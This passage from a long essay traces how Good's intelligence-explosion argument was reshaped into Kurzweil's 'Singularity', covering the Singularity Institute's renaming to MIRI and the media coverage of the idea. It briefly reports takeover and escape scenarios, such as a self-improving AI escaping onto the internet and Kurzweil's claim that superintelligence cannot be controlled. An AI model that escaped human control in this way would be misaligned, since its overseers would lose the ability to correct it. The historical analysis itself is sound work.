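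Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. The longest tasks they could complete at 80 per cent reliability took people about 15 minutes, and that length had barely changed by July. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks at the same reliability. Naam adds that Anthropic's records showed no research tasks that AI had completed entirely on its own.

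OpenAI's data are a useful correction to benchmark scores, but they measure independence more than speed. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has been happening, since people there still directed the work. Naam also wrote before METR published those findings, when the case for an acceleration was weaker. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of publicly released models alone could still support the view that the underlying pace was unchanged, and the speed-up became clear only when unreleased models were included.

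In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith reports a different doubt, raised by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where machines went from failing at simple addition to proving major theorems within a few years. He expects a similar jump in AI research if it, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the testing of many small ideas.

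Surveys of experts do not resolve the disagreement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance could agree. In METR's August 2025 forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave 8 per cent.

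Even a self-sustaining loop might fall short of what Good described. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help make AI software more efficient, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A system could come to excel at speeding up programs and solving mathematical problems, where it can check its own answers millions of times, while improving much more slowly at running a company or judging which scientific questions matter. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities to keep going. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at everything, so his conclusion also requires gains in narrow capabilities to carry over to broad ones.

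## How did the word "Singularity" come to stand for something other than Good's argument?

Good did not call his intelligence explosion a singularity. Vinge applied the word to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil then brought it to a much larger audience, but used it to mean a merger of people and machines around 2045, driven by exponential progress in technology. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute objected that this was a different idea, but it also used the word in the name of its popular conference. It sold the conference in December 2012 and changed its name the following month.

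In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition does not mention machines that design machines. He writes that the "key idea" behind the Singularity is that technological change is accelerating and technology's powers are growing exponentially. In the praise printed at the front of the book, Janet Maslin of the *New York Times* likewise gives his main idea as the "snowballing" of technological knowledge. Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, credits him there with uniting all the strands of talk about the Singularity in one volume.

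### Curves and a date

Kurzweil bases his account of the Singularity on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of the last stage to create the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. The computer industry, for example, consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year by the time he wrote.

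Kurzweil derives the date of 2045 from the price of computing:

- He estimates that imitating one human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would take 10²⁶.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will provide 10²⁶. That matches the whole human race.
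- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new computers will then provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of the human race.

Kurzweil did not place the Singularity in the early 2030s, because he thought merely matching human capacity would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes his date for the Singularity as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to greatly disrupt society. No step of the calculation depends on how good machines are at designing their successors.

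Kurzweil's date does depend on the curve getting steeper. A billionfold improvement takes about 30 doublings, and he allows roughly 13 years for it, or one doubling every five months. At the rate he gave for his own time, about one doubling a year, the threshold would be reached in the early 2060s.

In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after adjusting for inflation, as when the earlier book appeared. Yearly doubling over those 18 years or so would have given a factor of about 260,000. The actual doubling time was about 16 months, longer than the one he had given in 2005, when he expected it to shrink. He still kept the date of 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". Progress in AI, which by then could write essays and pass bar exams, supported that claim better than the curve from which he had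 calculated the date.

### Merging with machines

For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence. On the jacket of *The Singularity Is Near*, the publisher instead described it as the merging of humans with machines ("The merging is the essence of the Singularity"). Kurzweil expects billions of blood-cell-sized robots called nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. The machine part of a person's intelligence would then at least double in power every year. Since the biological part would stay the same, nearly all of a person's thinking would eventually take place in the machine part.

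Other nanobots would destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and clear away toxins, so that people could live indefinitely without ageing. Kurzweil describes machines that deliver nutrients straight to the blood, which would let people eat for pleasure alone, and robotic red blood cells that would let them go for hours without oxygen. He also discusses uploading, which he separates from the brain research on which his AI forecast relies. Copying a particular person's mind is harder than learning how a region of the brain works, for which researchers need to scan only enough of its connections to find the pattern.

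Unlike Good, Kurzweil addresses the reader's own life. He uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. In the dialogues that close several chapters, Molly, a woman from 2004, questions George, a machine intelligence from 2048, and asks whether she will end up as its pet.

The merger also changes what happens to people. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to leave human intelligence "far behind". Kurzweil answers that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because people will have joined with them and because their designs will derive from the human brain. This is limited reassurance, since a machine modelled on a human brain could still have goals that are bad for everyone else, even if we call it human. Kurzweil recognised some of this danger. He writes that superintelligence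 "innately cannot be controlled", and his chapter on dangers includes a section on protection from unfriendly AI.

### What place does Good's loop have in the books?

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil prints Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his inference to an intelligence explosion as an epigraph, next to a long passage from Vinge, and credits Good again in a short history of the idea. The next chapter opens with a quotation from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.

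Kurzweil also argues for the loop in his own words. Once machines can do engineering as people do, he writes, they will be able to access and change their own source code, in a feedback cycle too fast for unaided people to follow. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times as intelligent as today's and thinking 1,000 times as fast. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would invent, among other things, technology to make themselves even more intelligent. At a million times the speed, an hour would produce about a century of progress. In the dialogue at the end of the chapter, Charles Darwin remarks that machines above the human level should be able to design their own next generation, and Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, calls this a "precarious runaway phenomenon".

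In Good's argument, the first ultraintelligent machine causes progress to depart from its earlier course, whereas Kurzweil uses self-improving machines to explain how progress can stay on the course he had already projected. Critics had argued that technical change could not keep accelerating, because it would become too fast for people to keep up with. Kurzweil replies that the trend can continue because machines will take over from people. They will improve their designs faster and faster, which he says is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for accelerating technical change.

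Kurzweil discusses the timing in "Runaway AI", a section of only five paragraphs. He accepts that the logic is valid but denies that human-level AI would set off an explosion at once. He argues that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get very far and would probably have trouble building even a simple computer, while a hundred scientists and engineers could improve a design they were able to inspect. He expects that around 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that nobody can tell from a person's. He thinks such a computer would be closer to the shoppers than to the engineers. On his timeline, machines would then need the 2030s to acquire the necessary skills and knowledge, and the great expansion of intelligence would follow in the mid-2040s.

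Kurzweil's shopping mall example is a good argument against the view that average human ability is enough to start an explosion, but it does less to explain a delay of 15 years. He also holds that machines can copy what they learn to one another almost instantly, and that a machine built like a brain, even from the circuits of 2004, could think a million times as fast as a person. At that speed, four years of study would take about two minutes. Scarce hardware might slow the first such machines, and some knowledge comes only from slow experiments, but Kurzweil attributes the delay to the time needed to master skills and knowledge.

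Kurzweil leaves this scheme largely in place in the 2024 sequel, subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He defines the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He now describes the law of accelerating returns as a loop in which information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This loop runs through the whole industry and lowers the price of computing. In his introduction, he predicts that self-improving AI and nanotechnology will unite people with their machines in the 2030s. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that he also describes an epiphany that machine learning systems would soon begin to improve themselves by designing more powerful neural networks. The article connects his trend in computing prices with the intelligence explosion that Good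 foresaw. The two ideas are compatible, but the trend began long before any machine could design another, so it is not evidence of Good's loop.

### "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity"

Yudkowsky had objected to Kurzweil's use of the word three years before the 2005 book. On 15 June 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, defended Kurzweil on a mailing list as someone who helped people understand the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil's outlook kept him from understanding it himself.

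Two of Kurzweil's remarks had astonished him. In a recent debate with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted AI beyond the human level in 2029, but said the Singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil's other remark, much like his answer about the chart of computer power, was that AIs that think a million times as fast as people were one more reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

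Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology". In this account, the "gears of industry" produce superhuman AI and then keep turning at the pace they would have kept without it. Yudkowsky's example was Kurzweil's timeline, in which $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain and, a decade later, of a thousand brains. Ten yearly doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, so human-level machines don't change the rate in this timeline. If the designers instead began to think a thousand times as fast, and only their thinking speed limited progress, a doubling that used to take a year would take about nine hours.

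He also complained that Kurzweil left nothing for anybody to do, and called his own circle "people with a cause" and Kurzweil "a man with an idea". In his account, when someone argued that a particular action would make a good outcome more likely, Kurzweil took this as admitting that the Singularity might not happen or might go wrong, and argued against it. Yudkowsky thought this was why Kurzweil always defended building AI by copying the brain, region by region. A general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner, but that approach was harder to defend on television.

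The post gives only one side's account of some conversations, so the book that followed is a fairer test of its criticisms. Kurzweil did include the feedback loop there, quoted Good and Yudkowsky, and devoted a chapter to dangers and defences, so the charge that he saw no room for action looks too strong by 2005. The central complaint has better support. In the book, as in the debate, human-level AI comes in 2029 and the Singularity well over a decade later, and self-improving machines allow the trend to continue. Kurzweil could reply that his curve had always bent upwards, which Yudkowsky's image of gears turning at an unchanging pace leaves out. But how much the curve bends depends on a pattern fitted to the past, and Yudkowsky had asked why minds of a new kind should follow that pattern.

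Yudkowsky nevertheless thought Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm. He reasoned that people who liked the "safe, sanitized" version might search for "Singularity" online and end up at the Singularity Institute. He said he could not ethically help spread that version himself, because he knew it was attractive but untrue.

### The institute and its conference

Four years later, in 2006, the institute and Kurzweil launched the first Singularity Summit, according to Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars*, a short history written soon after the renaming. Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005, calls the annual Summit its main publicity effort. Well-known speakers made the institute more respectable by appearing there, whether or not they shared its views.

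Speakers at the Summit talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. Members of the institute sometimes spoke about the intelligence explosion, but they also often spoke about other subjects, such as rationality and the scientific process. Some speakers addressed the argument directly, as Chalmers did in 2009. Fox still thought that the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. A supporter who commented on Fox's history had found it bizarre to give a stage to people who did not really agree with the institute.

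Kurzweil was also on the institute's board in varying capacities in the years up to 2010, though he seems to have played little part in running it. Another commenter, citing the minutes of board meetings, reported that for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was a member. The commenter had joined later and had no first-hand knowledge.

In 2008 Kurzweil became the driving force behind a separate organization, Singularity University, which teaches people about new technologies and encourages them to use these to benefit humanity. According to Fox, the university and the institute had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". He thought the university had little to do with the Singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because it dealt with the next generation of gadgets rather than a transformation of human life in the 2040s. A commenter expected the university to dispute this,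 since it prepared people to contribute to accelerating change. Fox had also heard its graduates use the word as a name for the university, saying "I was at Singularity last week" as others might speak of Harvard.

Some of the institute's supporters wanted to give the word up. In 2010, after a long newspaper article on the Singularity focused on Kurzweil, one of them suggested on an online forum that the institute might have to stop using the word for the intelligence explosion, because people now associated it with utopian stories about the future. Another pointed out that the institute would then need a new name. The same discussion turned to a Facebook group that asked its members to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month. The group chose that time to match 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

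In 2012 someone writing for the institute asked the forum to suggest new names for it. The writer said that an AI researcher had responded to a summary of the institute's work by criticizing Kurzweil's curves, and blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near* for what most people now understood by "Singularity". Replies were divided. One supporter had seen a distinguished academic dismiss the institute because of its name, and another knew somebody who thought the institute only ran the Summit. Others valued the name because it attracted intelligent people interested in accelerating change, and one objected that the institute was considering an expensive step based on anecdotes. Suggestions included the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute. The second would have restored the link to Good's argument, but supporters doubted that anyone outside their circle had heard of him.

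According to the post, the institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year. But Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and on 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it would become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI explained in the official notice that it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, "to avoid brand confusion" between the two organizations. Fox describes a broader deal, in which the university paid for the whole "Singularity" brand. He adds that "artificial intelligence" had been an awkward phrase since the field's slump in the early 1990s, so the new name removed two unwelcome terms.

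The notice gives reasons for the choice of name, but does not mention Kurzweil's curves or the complaint that people thought the institute believed in them. In MIRI's market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". A general name would also suit the institute's move towards technical research, now that it had passed the Summit to the university and its work on rationality to a separate centre. The official and unofficial explanations are compatible, since the sale accounts for the timing and the earlier discussions help to explain why the institute was willing to give up a name that its staff and supporters liked.

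### Did the institute lose the word or give it away?

The institute, a small nonprofit, could not have prevented the change of meaning because it had no means of competing with a major publisher and a famous inventor. It adopted Vinge's word in 2000, and Kurzweil redefined it in his book five years later, before the first Summit.

The institute's own choices probably made the confusion worse. Yudkowsky had identified the problem by 2002 and set out the three schools in 2007, yet from 2006 the institute ran a yearly Singularity Summit that mixed them, with Kurzweil as a partner. This was understandable, because the Summit attracted attention and speakers that a conference on the intelligence explosion alone might not have. Kurzweil's readers were also the people most likely to take an interest, as Yudkowsky had foreseen. But the event also encouraged newcomers to assume that the institute's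 argument was the same as Kurzweil's. Nobody has measured how many of them got that impression at the Summit and how many already had it from Kurzweil's book.

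## Do popular accounts leave the intelligence explosion out?

The best-known popular accounts of the Singularity usually mention that machines might design better machines. Six accounts published between 2007 and 2013 all describe this loop in some form, although three never name Good. The accounts mostly do not discuss whether the loop would work. Several describe it early and then give far more space to uploading and life extension. After 2013, prominent coverage turned from immortality to the danger of superintelligence, and by 2026 news organizations were using the term "intelligence explosion" in roughly Good's sense.

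### What counts as leaving it out?

A writer can omit the intelligence explosion by never saying that smarter machines could build machines smarter still. A writer can also mention this loop without basing any claim on it. One way to tell is to delete the sentences about the loop and check whether any later claim loses its support. A claim that people would have only days to react to a self-improving machine would lose its support, but a claim that an enzyme might keep people young by repairing the ends of their chromosomes would not.

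Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on the second Singularity Summit for the American magazine *Reason*. *Waiting for the Rapture* introduced the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*'s special issue on the Singularity in June 2008. Lyons (2009), in *I, Robot*, profiled Kurzweil for *Newsweek*, and Lev Grossman (2011) wrote a *Time* cover story about Kurzweil and his followers. The American conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck ended his book *Cowards* (2012) with a chapter called "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". The forum post *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* reproduces the chapter. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), tells Good's story.

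| Account | Describes the loop? | Names Good? | Uploading or life extension? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, 2007 | yes | yes | life extension, in passing | Yudkowsky and other Summit speakers |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 (introduction) | yes, briefly | no | both, as targets of criticism | the magazine's own view, mainly of Kurzweil |
| Lyons, 2009 | yes, three times | no | both, prominently | Kurzweil |
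| Time, 2011 | yes, briefly | yes, with a shortened quotation | both, prominently | Kurzweil, then the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey |
| Beck, 2012 | yes, with a definition | no | both, as benefits | Kurzweil's books and the Singularity Institute's papers |
| Barrat, 2013 (chapter on Good) | yes | yes, with the full sentence | neither, in the account of Good's idea | Good's writings and friends |

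This sample is small and not random. Five of the accounts were prominent or had well-known authors, and Bailey's is included as a counter-example because he explained the argument unusually well. Even a random sample of six would leave a lot of room for doubt, because if a quarter of all popular accounts omitted the loop, all six would still include it about 18 per cent of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18). These are also long pieces, and an article of several thousand words has more room to mention an idea than one of three hundred.

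### Describing the loop and naming Good

Lyons never mentions Good, yet he explains the loop more fully than Grossman, who quotes Good. Near the start of the *Newsweek* profile, Lyons says that machines will overtake people and then create even smarter technology. After giving Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machines, he adds that computers will then engineer their own replacements and progress will speed up sharply. Later he describes the thousand enhanced scientists from Kurzweil's book, who begin by making themselves cleverer. Without these passages about the loop, a reader would not know why progress should become so fast after 2029.

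The intelligence explosion is not the main subject of Lyons's profile, though. The profile opens with Kurzweil's wish to become a cyborg and closes with his hope of living forever with his resurrected father. In between, it describes the 150 dietary supplements he takes each day and his plan to have his body frozen if he dies too soon. For evidence, Lyons checks Kurzweil's record as a forecaster and finds many of his predictions for 2009 badly wrong. Kurzweil had expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by then, but the fastest had only just passed one quadrillion.

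Kurzweil sent *Newsweek* a long letter of complaint. He defended his predictions, pointed out that he had written extensively about the dangers of technology, and denied saying that he was certain to live forever. He had told Lyons that he had a good chance of surviving until the necessary medicine existed, but that he could get an untreatable disease tomorrow. Lyons had written little about self-improving machines and a lot about staying alive, and Kurzweil did not object to either.

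Beck reaches the opposite verdict on the same forecasts, counting 78 per cent of Kurzweil's 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. One example is the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, which *Newsweek* had listed as false. Its accuracy depends on whether a music player counts as a portable computer. Either way, skill at predicting consumer products is weak evidence about what would happen if machines took over designing machines.

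Beck nevertheless offers the clearest definition in the sample. He complains that Kurzweil defines the Singularity "rather vaguely" and contrasts this with an older, more precise notion, the intelligence explosion, which happens when people create an AI better than they are at designing AI. He does not say whose notion it was. The chapter's references include Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk and the survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon. A sidebar includes a warning that no AI people know how to build would want what people want.

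Beck defines the explosion, then uses it to support a political argument that hardly needs it. His examples of upheaval are the collapse of record shops and the troubles of booksellers, which ordinary technical progress had already caused. He blames officials and established companies that resist change, and concludes that "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be." That contradicts his own sidebar, where the machines' goals are the problem. According to one commenter on the post, Beck openly says that he uses ghostwriters. If so, the chapter may reflect a ghostwriter's reading more than Beck's beliefs.

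The IEEE Spectrum introduction is more precise about timing than the other magazine pieces. It describes cycles in which superintelligent machines produce smarter successors, each generation taking weeks or days, and predicts explosive economic growth as a result. It also acknowledges that some versions of the Singularity do not include eternal life, and says the debate has "too much fixation on death avoidance". But the introduction itself opens with uploading and immortality, and it later claims that the idea of a conscious machine is central to every version. That claim is wrong, because Good's argument does not require the machines to be conscious.

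The claim about consciousness also fits the magazine's choice of contributors. Three of them wrote about consciousness, and another reported on efforts to map the brain. Others covered nanotechnology, robotics and the economics of a world with very capable machines. The special issue covered the intelligence explosion better than its introduction suggests, because it closed with Vinge. In an extract on Gizmodo, he describes a hard takeoff, in which one successful experiment transforms the world within hours. He supports this with an analogy to the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals.

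Bailey had shown a year earlier that a general magazine could cover all this in an ordinary news report. He sets out Yudkowsky's three schools, names Good as the modern originator of the intelligence explosion, and explains the loop in Yudkowsky's terms. He also repeats a calculation from Yudkowsky's talk, that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Much of the rest of the article follows from the loop, including the worry that a self-improving AI might escape onto the internet with the emotional stability of a teenage boy. Life extension comes up once, when a speaker imagines AIs doing the work of 100,000 scientists on it. The article has small faults, such as dating Vinge's idea to the 1970s, but readers would learn from it that people used one word for several theses.

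The four magazine pieces and Beck's chapter do not discuss whether each improvement would be large enough or quick enough to keep the process going. Bailey comes closest, reporting that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, saw no acceleration in life expectancy or in the world economy, which had grown steadily at about 1.6 per cent a year for a century. However, Norvig was questioning accelerating change, and Bailey himself assumes the process would keep going when he writes that an AI brought up like a child would have an "unlimited capacity" to increase its intelligence.

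Omitting the returns on cognitive reinvestment matters more than omitting Good's name, because the argument depends on those returns. Journalists had little to read on the subject, however. Apart from the 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, the detailed treatments came later, from Chalmers in 2010 and Yudkowsky in 2013.

### Good in *Time*

Grossman's story reached far more people than any of the technical writing. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, it was the cover story of the 21 February 2011 issue, titled "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that all the magazine's editions worldwide carried the same cover, and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far in the popular media.

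Grossman's Time article clearly includes the intelligence explosion, and it describes the loop early. Grossman writes that once computers match human intelligence, they will improve ever faster because they will take over their own development from their slower-thinking creators. He asks readers to imagine a computer scientist that is itself a superintelligent computer and never takes a break. A few paragraphs later, the article gives Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his argument that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. It also correctly says that Vinge attached the word "singularity" to Good's scenario.

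But Grossman quotes Good to show that the Singularity is not a wholly new idea, and does not mention him again. The article turns to Kurzweil's career and then to his curves. The date of 2045 is based on the falling price of computing, as it is in Kurzweil's book, so Grossman could have cut both the quotation and the paragraph on machines that develop themselves without affecting the date.

Grossman's longest discussion of any single hope or danger is six consecutive paragraphs on life extension. He describes a Harvard Medical School experiment in which the enzyme telomerase reversed age-related damage in mice, and de Grey's plan to treat ageing as seven kinds of repairable damage. Neither involves machine intelligence, but Kurzweil's own plan does, and Grossman explains the difference well. Kurzweil takes up to 200 pills and supplements a day to stay alive until superintelligent machines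 can solve ageing for him. However, Grossman never says how much of that superintelligence would come from the loop and how much from cheaper hardware.

Grossman's objections also do not address Good's inference. He says that most serious critics ask whether a computer can truly become intelligent, and quotes the biologist Dennis Bray on the enormous number of states a living cell can take. He then asks whether a machine would be conscious and whether an uploaded person would still be the same person.

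The *Time* story therefore mentions the intelligence explosion but makes very little use of it. The cover line suggests a story about immortality more strongly than the text does, so it would be an exaggeration to call it only that. Contemporaries disagreed about the emphasis. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* found that most of the attention went to Kurzweil and de Grey, but The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* said that AI might make the human species obsolete by 2045 and put computers that think like people first in its list of predictions.

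*Time* itself preferred the cover's version. Two years later, it ran the material again in a special publication on genius. Kurzweil's press archive lists the piece as Grossman (2013), in *The next age of reason*, and describes its subject as a "radical vision for humanity's immortal future".

### The *New York Times*, NPR and short descriptions

The table leaves out two other prominent accounts because the evidence about them comes from critics and listeners. Their comments show what each piece concentrated on, but not whether it described the loop or named Good.

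The *New York Times* ran a long feature on the Singularity in its Sunday business section in June 2010. In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, the science writer John Horgan called it an "enormous puff piece" on Kurzweil. Horgan quotes its statement that Kurzweil planned to live for hundreds of years and bring back the dead, and mentions its account of executives and investors competing for places on Singularity University courses that cost as much as $25,000. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such hopes, largely agreed with Horgan's description and said that the article "narrowly explores Kurzweil and the Singularity University". Both sources are hostile, which makes them less than ideal evidence, but they agree that the feature focused on Kurzweil, and the statement Horgan quotes supports this.

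Horgan replies that all predictions about the Singularity involve superintelligence and immortality, which is not true of Good's argument or of any of Yudkowsky's three schools. He had made a similar mistake before. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admits that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. This is one documented case of the confusion that the Singularity Institute's supporters worried about, and it involved a professional science writer who spoke at the institute's own Summit that year.

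NPR, the American public radio network, took a different approach in January 2011 with a short report called "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?" In *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arundelo (2011) says that the reporter interviewed Yudkowsky and others from the Singularity Institute. Listeners on the forum noted that the report began with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and mentioned *The Terminator*. They regretted that the only quotation from Yudkowsky contained the phrase "intergalactic civilization". One of them still thought the report took the idea more seriously than earlier coverage, and another found it more pessimistic than other recent pieces. Its title echoes Good's "last invention", and its subject was evidently danger, whereas *Time*'s story a month later was about immortality.

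Outright omission is easier to find in short descriptions than in long articles. Else (2009), in *A singular view of the future*, an interview for *New Scientist*, introduces the Singularity as a time "when humans merge with machines, become smart and live forever", and says that Kurzweil came up with it. The introduction doesn't mention the loop, Good or Vinge. The announcement of a radio programme, *Diane Rehm interviews Ray Kurzweil*, credits Kurzweil with Good's most famous phrase, which calls intelligent machines the last invention that humanity needs to make. It invites listeners to a discussion of "attaining immortality through technology", but doesn't explain why no further inventions would be necessary.

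Yet even a short description can include the intelligence explosion. *Singularities Surround Us*, a piece from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, opens with the popularity of Kurzweil's book and the launch of Singularity University, then defines the Singularity as the time when computers are smart enough to build even smarter ones. So writers who started from Kurzweil did not have to leave the idea out. However, a reader who saw only introductions and cover lines might well never have come across it.

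### Good's shortened quotation

Barrat made a different complaint about how people present Good. He wrote that Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine is "rarely left out" of discussions of AI and the Singularity, and that it belongs there, but that two important ideas are almost always missing. One is the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The other is the proviso at the end of the passage, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

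The phrase "rarely left out" fits specialist writing and books better than magazines. Vinge, Kurzweil, Chalmers and Yudkowsky all cite Good. Three of the six accounts in the table don't name him, and one of the three that do is Barrat's own. Only *Time* and Barrat print the passage, since Bailey names Good without quoting him.

*Time* supports Barrat on the proviso. Grossman ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good's sentence continues after a comma, without marking the cut. Barrat first prints the same shortened version, but he marks the cut with dots and restores the missing words a few paragraphs later. Vinge's 1993 essay is a counter-example, since it quotes the sentence with the proviso. Barrat gives no count, and a handful of quotations can't establish how often writers drop the proviso, but they do show that the shortened form had reached a very large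 readership.

The paper's opening sentence is separate from the passage that people quote, which begins with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A writer who leaves out the opening sentence has chosen not to add a second quotation, rather than cutting the first one short. Vinge's quotation also starts with the definition.

The two omissions also change Good's meaning in opposite directions. Cutting the opening sentence hides how badly he wanted the machine, and cutting the proviso hides the condition he attached to its usefulness. The remaining prediction is confident but seems neither hopeful nor worried, so a writer can use it equally well to introduce a story about eternal life or one about extinction. *Time* returns to the danger much later, when it says that the Singularity Institute wants to make sure AI is friendly, but it doesn't connect this with Good, so a reader would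 naturally assume that he had never thought about control.

Barrat took the missing words as evidence of what Good intended. He thought Good saw people beset by problems, such as the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. Barrat connected this view with the war, when Good helped run early computing machines to break the codes of an enemy that threatened his country. Barrat admits that the codebreaking did not lead directly to the paper. Good gave a more technical explanation in a 1996 interview, saying that he was moved to write the paper after looking into artificial neural networks.

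### From immortality to danger

*Our Final Invention* belonged to a new kind of popular account, whose main question was whether people would survive. KCRW, a Californian radio station, introduced Barrat's book alongside the fears of Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, who thought he was more likely to die from a runaway AI advance than from cancer or heart disease. Kurzweil, by contrast, had hoped that the same technology would save people from heart disease.

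Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave journalists an Oxford philosopher to interview on the subject. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled him in the *New Yorker* under a subheading about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". The older hopes remained, but they now appeared alongside the possibility of disaster. Some authors still covered mind uploading and the intelligence explosion together. A review on the website of The BMJ, a medical journal, describes how Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017) covers people who are trying to upload minds and also the intelligence explosion, which it credits to Good. The combination suited a book about people who want to overcome the limits of the human body.

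By the 2020s, the word "singularity" could appear in popular coverage without any promise of long life. In a podcast from the news site WhoWhatWhy, the journalist Matthew Hutson discussed his *New Yorker* article "Can We Stop Runaway AI?", and the programme defined the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. This definition is closer to Vinge's than to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. It still leaves out the intelligence explosion that Good thought would follow, although "runaway" in the article's title suggests it.

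NPR offers an unusually direct comparison, because the same reporter covered the subject in 2011 and again in 2025. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste (2025) asks what happens when people build a machine smarter than themselves. His introduction explains the problem of aligning AI with human interests and "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that superhuman AI will wipe people out. He says that machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder. NPR ran the story with a photograph of Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The story's title uses "superintelligence" where the 2011 title used "Singularity".

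The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, presented Soares in much the same way on its podcast that year. The questions in its introduction are what superintelligent AI is, how soon it might come, and whether the United States, China and other countries could agree to stop developing it. Neither introduction explains the loop.

So a story about extinction can leave out the intelligence explosion, just as one about immortality can. The omission does less harm in the newer stories about extinction, because Soares and Yudkowsky's warning would still apply if people built a superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. A journalist can therefore report their main conclusion accurately without mentioning Good's argument, but readers will miss one reason to expect that there might be little time to react.

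Barrat made the idea more prominent. He titled the chapter on Good in *Our Final Invention* "The Intelligence Explosion", and in 2025 he used the same words as the title of a book.

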